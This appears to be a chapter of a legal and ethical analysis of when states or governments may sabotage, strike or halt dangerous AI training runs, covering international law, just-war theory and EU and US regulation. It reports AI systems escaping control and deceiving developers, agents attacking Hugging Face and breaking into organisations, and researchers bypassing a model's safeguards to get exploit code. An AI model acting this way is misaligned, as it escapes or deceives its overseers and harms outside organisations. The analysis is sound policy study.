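- Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations and asks whether the operation is an unlawful intervention.

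Intervention means coercing a state over something it has the right to decide for itself. When no treaty applies, a state has the right to decide whether to train a large model, and sabotage meant to make it give up its AI programme looks coercive. This is less clear if the sabotage stays secret, because the government may think the training run simply failed and not realise that anyone is pressuring it.

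A state can sometimes justify an otherwise unlawful operation as a countermeasure, a response to another state's breach. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are the usual source for the conditions. The other state must already have broken an obligation. The response must aim to make it comply, be proportionate to the injury, avoid force and be reversible as far as possible. The injured state should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, but it can act sooner if delay would defeat its rights.

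Fear that a state will break a rule does not justify countermeasures, so they cannot be used against a rival's training run. They are more plausible after a foreign government steals model weights. Even then, the victim has to show that the theft broke international law, and states have never clearly banned espionage. The intrusion itself could be a breach under the French view of sovereignty, but it might not be under the British view. A government that uses the British view to defend its own sabotage therefore makes it harder to respond lawfully to theft.

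If a criminal group stole the weights, the victim's legal case would depend on whether the state where the group operates had itself broken international law. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. A government that knew about the group and did nothing might have broken this rule, but one that was trying to catch the thieves would not have. Asking a government that was already pursuing the thieves to seize the stolen copy, or to consent to a joint operation, would be lawful and more likely to work.

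### The plea of necessity

Article 25 of the same articles covers emergencies in which the other state may have done nothing wrong. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other efforts to stop the oil spill failed, Britain bombed the abandoned wreck to burn the remaining oil, and nobody protested.

Suppose leaked records show that a system in training abroad is escaping its developer's control, and a foreign government wants to pause the run for a month through a cyber operation that damages nothing. It would have to meet these conditions:

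1. The operation protects an essential interest. The lives of a country's population clearly qualify.
2. The peril is grave and imminent. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), Hungary had stopped work on a shared dam project because it feared environmental damage. The Court said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. Records of a system escaping might be enough, whereas a general forecast that large models are dangerous would not.
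3. There is no other way to protect the interest. This is stricter than last resort, because a lawful alternative counts even if it is more expensive or less convenient. A government that had not shown the developer its evidence would probably fail.
4. The operation does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A month's delay to one model might pass. An operation that also shut down hospitals would not.
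5. The government did not contribute substantially to the emergency. This is awkward for a state whose own race to build advanced AI led its rival to cut corners.
6. The rule it is breaking does not exclude the plea.

The last condition and a separate article protecting the most fundamental rules of international law make necessity almost useless as a defence of armed strikes. Britain's bombing of an empty wreck on the high seas offers little precedent for bombing another country's data centre. A government that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation for the damage it caused.

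Necessity could excuse a short, reversible interruption in a rare and well-documented emergency. Some states accept that necessity can cover cyber operations, but basing a policy on it would be risky because the government would usually have to decide in secret whether its own action was justified.

Gill discusses the looser idea that other states may tolerate an unlawful use of force as excusable. His possible examples are the blockade of Cuba in 1962, NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 and Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor. He thinks that in each case a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible and the force did not exceed what the emergency required. Toleration may reduce the political damage from breaking the law, but the attacker cannot count on it beforehand.

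### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once an armed conflict exists, the law of armed conflict determines what the parties may attack. It binds the aggressor and the victim alike, so bombing a particular building can comply with it even if starting the war was illegal. A first strike on a rival's data centre would itself begin a conflict, so the attacker would have to comply with both this law and the law on when states may use force.

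A data centre is a lawful target only if it is a military objective, which means that it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says that a centre that supports military intelligence, planning or targeting could meet this test. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the Amazon sites Iran struck in the Gulf in March 2026 provided such support. ICT4Peace found that the public record did not establish this. The security researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the centre he was discussing was very likely purely civilian and therefore an unlawful target.

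The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that international law treats every object as either military or civilian, even if it has both uses. A data centre that mostly serves banks can therefore become a military objective because of the military work it also does. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that states have targeted dual-use objects more and more widely in recent decades, at great risk to civilians.

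A centre where an army runs its current targeting software is fairly easy to classify as a military objective. A training run is harder to classify because its product does not exist yet. The attacker would have to rely on the centre's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, and show that the developer's side planned to use the model in military action. The hope that destroying the run might prevent defeat several years later is probably too speculative to count as a definite military advantage. If the danger is that a civilian model will escape, the run may contribute nothing to military action, so the military-objective test could protect the run that outsiders fear most.

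Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must verify what it is, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit. The attacker must also call off the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. These duties appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified, but most of the duties also bind those states as customary law.

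The attacks in the Gulf interrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether economic losses like these count in the proportionality assessment. Deaths at a hospital that lost its computer systems should count if the attacker could foresee them. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, discuss data centres that serve both hospitals and military targeting. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the question of whether states should keep military and civilian clouds physically separate. Separation would protect civilians in a war and make it easier for outsiders to identify a military AI project.

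It is also unclear whether data can be a target in its own right. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought data was not an "object" under the existing rules. On their view, deleting model weights without damaging anything physical might not count as an attack, in which case the rules on choosing targets would not apply. But that view would leave hospital records and other civilian files with little protection.

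### The rules applied to three cases

| Rule | The rival's run | The hidden cluster | The stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | No: a training run is not an armed attack. | No: suspicious chip purchases are not evidence of an attack. | Not for the theft itself; possibly if someone uses the model for a destructive attack. |
| Security Council | The rival can veto action if it is a permanent member. | Possible if no permanent member protects the host. | Possible, unless a permanent member stole the copy or protects the thief. |
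| Existing breach | None, unless the run breaks a specific treaty, such as the ban on biological weapons. | None: the host never joined the agreement. | Perhaps, if a government carried out the theft or knowingly sheltered the thieves. |
| Export controls | Lawful unless a trade treaty forbids them. | Lawful on the same condition, and more useful if the host makes no chips. | Lawful on the same condition, but the thief may already have enough chips. |
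| Countermeasures | No, because there is no breach to answer. | No, for the same reason. | Non-forcible measures against a responsible state. |
| Necessity | At most a brief interruption, with specific evidence that control is failing. | Very unlikely while nobody knows what the chips are doing. | Possibly deletion from a foreign server, if grave harm is near and the host cannot act in time. |
| Target in an armed conflict | Only if the site contributes to military action. | Only after the attacker has verified its military use. | The server may be a target if enemy forces use the model, but harm to its other users counts. |

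## Moral limits on harming people to prevent a future danger

Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would probably kill people who haven't attacked anyone. The technicians and guards on duty may not know what the chips are computing, and the finished model might have been harmless. Even if the attack was legal and likely to save more lives than it took, those people could still have a justified complaint against the attacker.

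An attacker can answer that complaint in two ways. He can argue that the victims were liable to be harmed, meaning that they had acted in a way that lost them their right against necessary and proportionate harm. For example, a man who tries to murder someone is liable to defensive force, so his intended victim does not wrong him by using it. Alternatively, the attacker can argue from moral necessity, accepting that the victims kept their rights but claiming that overriding those rights was the only way to prevent something much worse.

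Jeff McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, explains why it matters whether an attacker appeals to liability or to necessity. You may kill several murderers to save one victim, because the murderers are liable to be killed. If you appeal to necessity instead, you must save more innocent people than you kill, and substantially more if you kill them deliberately as a means. You also owe compensation to the people you harm out of necessity.

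### Walzer's "sufficient threat"

Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike before an attack is imminent, but only against a "sufficient threat". The other side must have clearly shown an intent to injure and prepared actively enough to make that intent dangerous. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk. Boastful speeches don't count, and neither does an ordinary arms build-up unless it breaks a limit the two sides have agreed on, openly or tacitly.

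Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. In May, Egypt massed troops in Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war. But Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists and could not keep them mobilised for long. Waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time, so he regards its first strike on 5 June as legitimate.

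The rival's run falls well short of Walzer's standard. A state that expects its model to be ahead of everyone else's has shown ambition but no intent to injure, and a large training run looks much like the build-up that Walzer excludes as grounds for attack. However, his exception for build-ups that break tacit limits could matter. If two states had publicly held back from fully automating AI research and one secretly began, the other would have a stronger moral complaint than it has now, even without a treaty.

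Loss of control does not fit Walzer's test because the developer does not intend to injure anyone. Advocates of force cannot drop the requirement of intent, because it helps justify killing soldiers. Walzer objects to purely preventive war because it kills soldiers who are doing nothing threatening, but a government's aggressive intent makes it fairer to treat its soldiers as instruments of that aggression. Advocates of force against a careless developer therefore need another justification for harming the people at the site.

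### Luban's exception for rogue states

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban argues that if states generally followed a rule letting them attack whenever fighting now was better than fighting later, it would permit far too many wars. The rule would rely on judgement where it is least reliable, because reasonable people disagree about distant threats, leaders seldom think rationally when the stakes are high, and nobody can find out after a preventive war whether the forecast was right. It would also create new threats, because two rivals who may each attack on the basis of a forecast have a new reason to fear each other and therefore to strike first. States might also use the rule as a pretext, but Luban puts more weight on the objections that apply even when everyone is honest.

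He makes an exception for rogue states, by which he means militaristic states with an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to threaten others. His model is Germany under Hitler. Against such a state, he would accept a very high probability of attack, perhaps 80%, in place of imminence. Only the likely victim could use this exception. For example, he thinks that even if Iraq had been building nuclear weapons in 2003, they would have threatened Iran or Israel rather than the United States.

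Luban refuses to reach the 80% by adding up small risks over many years. A 10% yearly chance of attack grows to 80% in a little over 15 years, but that figure mostly reflects the possibility that circumstances or intentions will change. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If every frontier training run had an independent 2% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one loss of control across 80 runs would be about 80%. That would be a strong reason to limit training in general, but it would not make any single run an imminent threat.

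The exception gives little support to action against AI projects. Luban excludes threats to a country's prosperity, because otherwise Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor on the grounds that the American navy could cut off its imports. A fear that AI will make a rival much richer would therefore not qualify. He also excludes harms that nobody intends. If only the size and probability of a harm mattered, he warns, a state that emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas would be a legitimate target.

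Excluding all unintended harms may go too far. Climate damage has many sources and builds up over decades, so bombing one emitter would fail the tests of last resort and chance of success even if unintended harms counted. An escaping AI system, by contrast, could be a single source of sudden harm. But a rule that counted unintended harms would still raise Luban's worry about how states would use it, since a state could claim a right to bomb its neighbour's ageing nuclear reactor or virus laboratory. Allowing only likely victims to act would not help much, because an uncontrolled AI might threaten everyone.

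### Liability before any harm is done

McMahan's earlier essay, *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, describes two imaginary people who are dangerous but have not yet hurt anyone. One is a five-year-old boy whose genes make it more than 99% likely that he will become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life, but not to kill him. Even this would be unjust to him, and society would have to go to great lengths to give him a happy life.

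The other is an old enemy of yours who knows you will soon be paralysed for a time and has a detailed plan to kill you then. The police do not believe you, and you have nowhere to go. McMahan thinks you may kill this man first without wronging him, because he has already begun to carry out a plan to murder you.

Even a reliable forecast that people will attack does not make them liable to be harmed. They can become liable before they attack, but only by doing something that makes them responsible for the danger. In war, the leaders who plan aggression are responsible, but a preventive attack mostly kills soldiers who may never have heard of the plan. McMahan concluded that preventive war could be just in principle but that its defenders could rarely justify it in practice.

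In the later work, McMahan argues that soldiers in peacetime can be liable if they chose to join the army, would obey an order to fight in an unjust war, and will soon receive such an order unless somebody prevents it. He relies partly on the example of a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian after a freak event. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because the driver chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk to others. He admits that not everyone agrees.

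David Rodin takes a stricter view in *The Problem with Prevention* (2007). He thinks people lose their right not to be attacked by engaging in wrongful aggression, so soldiers who have not yet done so still have that right.

The driver example does not imply that every AI developer is liable merely for knowingly imposing a risk on others. Careful drivers also impose such a risk, and nobody may shoot them on their way to the cinema. The driver becomes liable only once her car is out of control and heading for someone. The example therefore supports force against a system that is already escaping much better than it supports force against a training run that might produce one.

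Advocates of early action will reply that it may be too late to act once control of an AI is lost. McMahan offers them some support. Suppose someone is seriously considering a murder, which raises the intended victim's risk of being murdered from almost nothing to 10%. If this is the only chance to intervene, McMahan sees no reason why the innocent person should have to bear that risk. But a person who contemplates murder is already doing something wrong. A developer may or may not be, depending on how large the risk is, what the developer knows about it, what precautions it takes, and whether the people exposed to the risk have had any say.

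A company that continued a training run despite good evidence that its system might kill millions of people would be more like a drunk driver than a careful one. That seems enough to make the company liable to be stopped, even at great expense to its owners. It does not make it permissible to kill the company's employees, because killing them would have to be necessary, and a government can stop a run by stopping the machines.

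On McMahan's view, a developer who sincerely believes that the risk is small may be blameless and still be liable to be harmed, because liability depends on the facts. By the same principle, if the model would have been harmless, its developers were not liable, however convincing the attacker's intelligence looked. For Randall Dipert (2006), the morality of preventive war depends more on the degree and kind of evidence for the threat. Good evidence might then excuse or even justify a mistaken attack, even though the people killed were innocent.

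### The people an attack would hurt

The people most responsible for a dangerous training run would usually be the least likely to be hurt in an attack on the data centre. The executives and officials who approved the run work elsewhere, and so do most of the engineers who designed it. The people in the data centre at night are mainly technicians and guards. They have a stronger claim to protection than the soldiers McMahan discusses, because those soldiers knew when they joined that they might have to fight, while an electrician who maintains a cooling system has made no such choice.

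The engineers have chosen to work on the model and know more about it, so they have a weaker claim not to be harmed. But on McMahan's account, the strength of that claim depends on how much each person adds to the danger. An engineer the company could replace within weeks adds very little. A safety researcher may reduce the danger, or increase it if her work leads the company to go ahead with a run it would otherwise have cancelled. Outsiders could hardly judge how much each employee adds, and an attack on the building would endanger everyone inside regardless of their contribution.

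Soldiers guarding the site meet McMahan's conditions only if their government is going to order them into an unjust war. A government racing carelessly to build AI may have no such plan. The guards arguably help to keep a dangerous project going, but they may know no more about it than the electrician does.

Patients whose hospital relies on the same data centre, and the banks and shops that rent computing time there, have contributed nothing to the run. An attacker can justify harming them only as an unavoidable side effect of preventing something far worse, even if the law of armed conflict counts the building as a military target. The attacker can later compensate a firm for lost business, but not a patient who died because a doctor could not see her records.

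McMahan thinks that, once we discount harms for uncertainty, only those of a "near-apocalyptic" size would justify a preventive war on grounds of necessity. This rules out most preventive wars, but people who fear loss of control over AI are predicting harm of that size. If a strike killed 200 people and lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million lives on average. The argument from necessity is more likely to fail because a strike would risk war and gain only a short delay, both of which the decision rule already counts.

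The rights of the people at the site still matter when a government chooses between methods. If it could pause a run for a month without hurting anyone, it would need a very strong reason to prefer a lethal strike that stopped the run for two months.

### Whether the rival would have the same right

A state that claims a right to stop a rival's training run has to explain why the rival may not stop the state's run. McMahan describes how critics raised this objection to the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and had made threats against the United States. Iraq could have said much the same about the United States. A state cannot answer the objection by saying that its own threats are just, because most people in most countries believe that about their own government. Luban notes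 that even Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 against making prevention a principle that every nation could use.

The objection is very damaging when the feared danger is domination. If the United States may sabotage a Chinese training run because the run could give China a decisive strategic advantage, China may sabotage an American run for the same reason. The principle would even favour whichever state was behind, since that state would have more to fear.

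A government could argue that a relevant difference between two states gives only one of them the right to stop the other from arming. According to McMahan, Luban argues that the presumption of equality we apply to persons does not obviously hold among states. It would be odd if Nazi Germany and its peaceful neighbours had had the same right to stop one another from arming. But the difference should be one that countries outside the rivalry would recognise, such as a record of recent invasions, rather than just a government's belief that its own side can be trusted with power.

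When two states are each training an AI that might escape human control, each state may have the same reason to stop both runs. Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 19%. If one state destroys the other's run and continues its own, the risk falls to 10%. Stopping its own run instead would reduce the risk just as much, without hurting anyone. If both states stop, the risk disappears until someone starts again. Applied consistently, the fear of losing control is therefore a much better reason for a mutual pause than for an attack by one side.

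The attacking state may answer that it cannot stop its own run first because its rival would then dominate it, but the rival has the same fear. It may also say that its run is safer. This could well be true, since some developers take more care than others, but the state should let outsiders check. A state that had already paused its comparable runs and opened them to inspection could demand the same from its rival much more credibly. Even then, each state might sincerely believe that the other was more careless, which is a good reason to let a third party decide.

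### Buchanan and Keohane's accountable institutions

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), accept that preventive force can be right, but only under institutions that hold states accountable for it. A state that wanted to act would sign a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. It would also agree in advance to let an impartial body judge afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its actions proportionate. States that opposed action would face the same review, and either side could face sanctions depending on the findings. A powerful state could deposit money beforehand to guarantee that it paid any compensation it owed, an arrangement the United States and Iran used to settle the hostage crisis in 1981.

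This gives states a reason not to exaggerate or dismiss a danger. However, the review would be harder to carry out for AI than for most weapons. Searchers could look for stockpiles after the invasion of Iraq, but after a successful attack on a training run there would be no finished model to test. Reviewers could still establish how large the run was and whether the developer had ignored warnings, but they would need the developer's records and the partly trained model. A bomb might destroy this evidence and a seizure would preserve it, so a state that expects a review has another reason to choose the less violent method.

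If the Security Council blocked action, Buchanan and Keohane would let the state take its case to a coalition of democratic states with its own accountability rules. This might work for the hidden cluster. It would look partisan against the rival's run if the attacker belonged to the coalition and the rival did not. Buchanan and Keohane later preferred an arrangement in which a state authorises intervention on its own territory in advance, under explicit conditions. A state that had agreed to this would have little basis to complain that others had violated its sovereignty, but its agreement would not make the technicians at the site liable to be harmed.

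*Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018) criticises proposals of this kind for neglecting what happens after a preventive war. Many theorists think that a war can be proportionate only if it is likely to lead to a just peace. A government seeking permission to stop an AI training run should have to say who would keep the developer from starting another, for how long, and what the developer's country would get in return.

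### Why private persons may not use force

The person in McMahan's example, who faces paralysis and whom the police will not protect, is a poor comparison for someone convinced that an AI company is about to kill everyone. In the example, one man has planned a murder, his death would end the danger, and the victim has no other option. AI developers are not planning a murder, and attacking any one person or building would not end the danger, because other companies and countries would carry on and the company under attack could probably resume its run.

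Even a higher estimate of the danger does not justify violence that would do nothing to reduce it. Such violence could easily make matters worse by driving companies into greater secrecy and discrediting the people who are trying to persuade governments to act.

Allowing each person to decide alone would also leave the decision to whoever was most badly mistaken. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that violence was justified, at least one of them would almost certainly do so. The symmetry objection also applies. If a fear of extinction entitled one person to attack a laboratory, someone who believed that AI was about to cure cancer could claim a right to attack the officials delaying it.

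The criterion of authority therefore rules out private violence, however grave the estimated risk. A government can question the developer, order a pause, compensate people it has harmed by mistake, and call off its action when the other side agrees to terms. A private attacker has no comparable way to test her judgement or correct her mistakes. Someone with strong evidence of danger has reason to take it to people with the authority to act. If they refuse, she can still publish it, protest, go to court or stop working on the project.

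Prominent supporters of state enforcement also reject private violence. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves the use of force to its member states. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a treaty to halt the most dangerous training, requires its protesters to be non-violent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in 2023 that states should enforce a halt by airstrike if necessary. He opposes attacks by individuals and argues that they would not stop AI development, because stopping it would take an international agreement backed by governments.

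## What governments may do to companies in their own territory

In the company's case, a system has already escaped and done damage, and the government can stop the successor's training without risking a war. The decision rule therefore allows action at a much lower probability of catastrophe. Suppose a one-month pause does 0.5 units of harm, delays benefits worth 0.4 units, and removes 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 9%, compared with 54% for the strike in the earlier example. But if a foreign competitor would soon build the same model anyway, the pause might remove only 2% of the risk, and the threshold would be about 38%.

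The requirements of authority and lawfulness are harder to meet at home. The legislature must have given officials the power to act. Officials usually have to tell the company their reasons and let it answer, and a court can cancel the order. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given him that power, and he had to return the mills.

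A government also has less excuse for acting on weak evidence at home, because it can usually get better evidence by asking. If it can read a company's incident logs within a week, it should do so before ordering a long halt.

### The European Union

The EU has the most explicit powers over AI models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties:

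1. It can demand documents and information. It has to state its legal basis and purpose but does not need evidence of danger.
2. It can test the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.
3. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk if the tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
4. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate.
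5. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or ignores these requests up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers give the Commission little control over a training run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell in Europe has to assess risks during training. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern its availability to customers. The Commission could probably ask the company about its run, but it has no clear power to stop it.

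The Commission could, however, act against the earlier model that caused the incident, if the company sells it in Europe. That would cost the company money and might persuade it to pause the successor. Since most frontier developers are American, the Commission mainly controls their access to the European market rather than the places where they train.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest of these developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

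The company's incident might not meet the law's definition. That definition covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A system that escaped and damaged some computers would meet neither condition. The incident would still count if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

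California can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. If the company had promised in its framework to stop training after an incident like this one, the state could fine it for continuing, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Neither New York's law nor California's lets officials halt a training run. California came closer in 2024 with a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction, but the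 governor vetoed it.

### Federal powers in the United States

No federal agency has a general power to halt a training run. Officials would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

| Power | What officials have to show | What it could do to the company's run |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, which fits a home-grown accident badly |
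| Defense Production Act: allocation | To control the civilian market, that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption | Direct chips to other uses |
| Defense Production Act: information | That the government needs the information for national defence | Make the company report on the run |
| Export licence letter | An unacceptable risk of a listed foreign use | Keep foreign nationals, including employees, from the weights |
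| Court injunction | A legal claim that is likely to succeed, and irreparable harm that is likely and not merely possible | Halt the run, if a judge accepts that it breaks some existing law |

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that Congress must periodically renew. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act's allocation power requires a finding of shortage, so a president who used it to stop a dangerous run would risk a court challenge like the one Truman lost.

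A Commerce rule on remote access to chips also took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five or six weeks but would need about ten years for a run a hundred times as large.

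In American export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. If a data centre will not identify its customers, a chip exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This standard of evidence is workable because the exporter can keep the chips while it asks.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Commerce now also claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A company that relied on the earlier advice could fairly complain that it had no warning.

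The rule does not restrict an American company that trains on its own chips in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removes a Biden-era export control on model weights. So if the government wanted to keep particular weights from foreigners, it would probably have to write to the developer individually.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

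The government had used such a letter five months earlier. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days before. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

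Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lutnick did not mention this in his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but did not say how the models could be used for military intelligence.

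The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the government's position was that the method made the model usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said that the flaws were minor. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the government did not publish its evidence when it gave the order.

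Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the order. If officials thought that foreigners could get dangerous capabilities from the model, it was prudent to stop access before settling the technical dispute. This is a good argument for a short suspension, because the government can lift it later but nobody can take back what a hacker has already learned.

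It is a weaker argument for this order. An American criminal could have used the same trick, so nationality had little to do with the danger. The letter was about military intelligence, so Anthropic could not rebut a concern about software flaws by answering it. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills, which raises doubt about its purpose. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still in court over that label.

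It is also unclear whether the law allowed the order. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Weights fit that rule fairly well, but a customer who sends questions to a model never receives them. The government could reply that customers may copy a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as an export of this kind. In January, the House had voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, when the case had made little progress.

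Anthropic was able to redeploy its models after it trained a new filter. It says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute requires such approval.

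A letter of this kind would be a poor way to stop the company's run, because the company's American employees could continue it. The letter could keep foreign employees away from the weights, which might slow the training, but Rozenshtein warns that it could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Limits on an order to halt

In the United States, the government must normally give a company notice and a hearing before it takes away property or stops a business. It can act first in an emergency. A 1977 law requires federal inspectors to stop a surface mine at once if it creates an imminent danger to the public. Mine operators challenged this requirement, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981, partly because the operators could get a prompt review afterwards. A law that let inspectors halt a training run on similar terms would probably survive the same challenge.

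A government acting on national security grounds still has a duty to explain itself. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farms near a naval base in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic too little information to meet that standard.

Companies may still find it hard to get a quick remedy. Congress exempted export controls from the usual rules for court review of agency actions, so a company has to argue that the order violates the Constitution or clearly goes beyond what the law allows. Judges can also disagree. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain label in two cases. One judge suspended the label, but an appeals court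 refused to do so in the other.

If the government takes a company's chips for its own use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for them. At the price in the first section, 30,000 H100s would cost almost $1 billion. A temporary halt is much less likely to require payment. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay for deleting the weights, although in 1928 the Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards without compensating the trees' owners. The government might choose to pay anyway, because a company that expects compensation has less reason to hide an incident.

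The right to free speech matters more for publishing weights than for training. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a file of weights is speech. Training a model is mostly conduct, so a government could probably halt a run for safety reasons without passing the strictest constitutional test. An order against an open release might have to pass that test, because it would block publication in advance.

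The closest precedent is from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked it because wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. A court might well block a release of dangerous weights for the same reason, but its order would become useless just as quickly if someone else published them.

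In the EU, a restriction on a company's freedom to do business must have a basis in law and be proportionate, so the Commission could not ban a model if a filter would be enough. The Commission normally has to state its exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can act sooner if the matter is urgent. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. In 2002, one of these courts upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed that might have made human infections harder to treat. It said that authorities need not wait until a danger is fully proved, but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The company's run would probably meet that test because a system has already escaped, but a run might not meet it just because it was very large.

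### What has made companies stop

Companies have recently halted some of their own work, and their reasons suggest what a practical trigger might be. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then suspended outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier trial-and-error training for several weeks.

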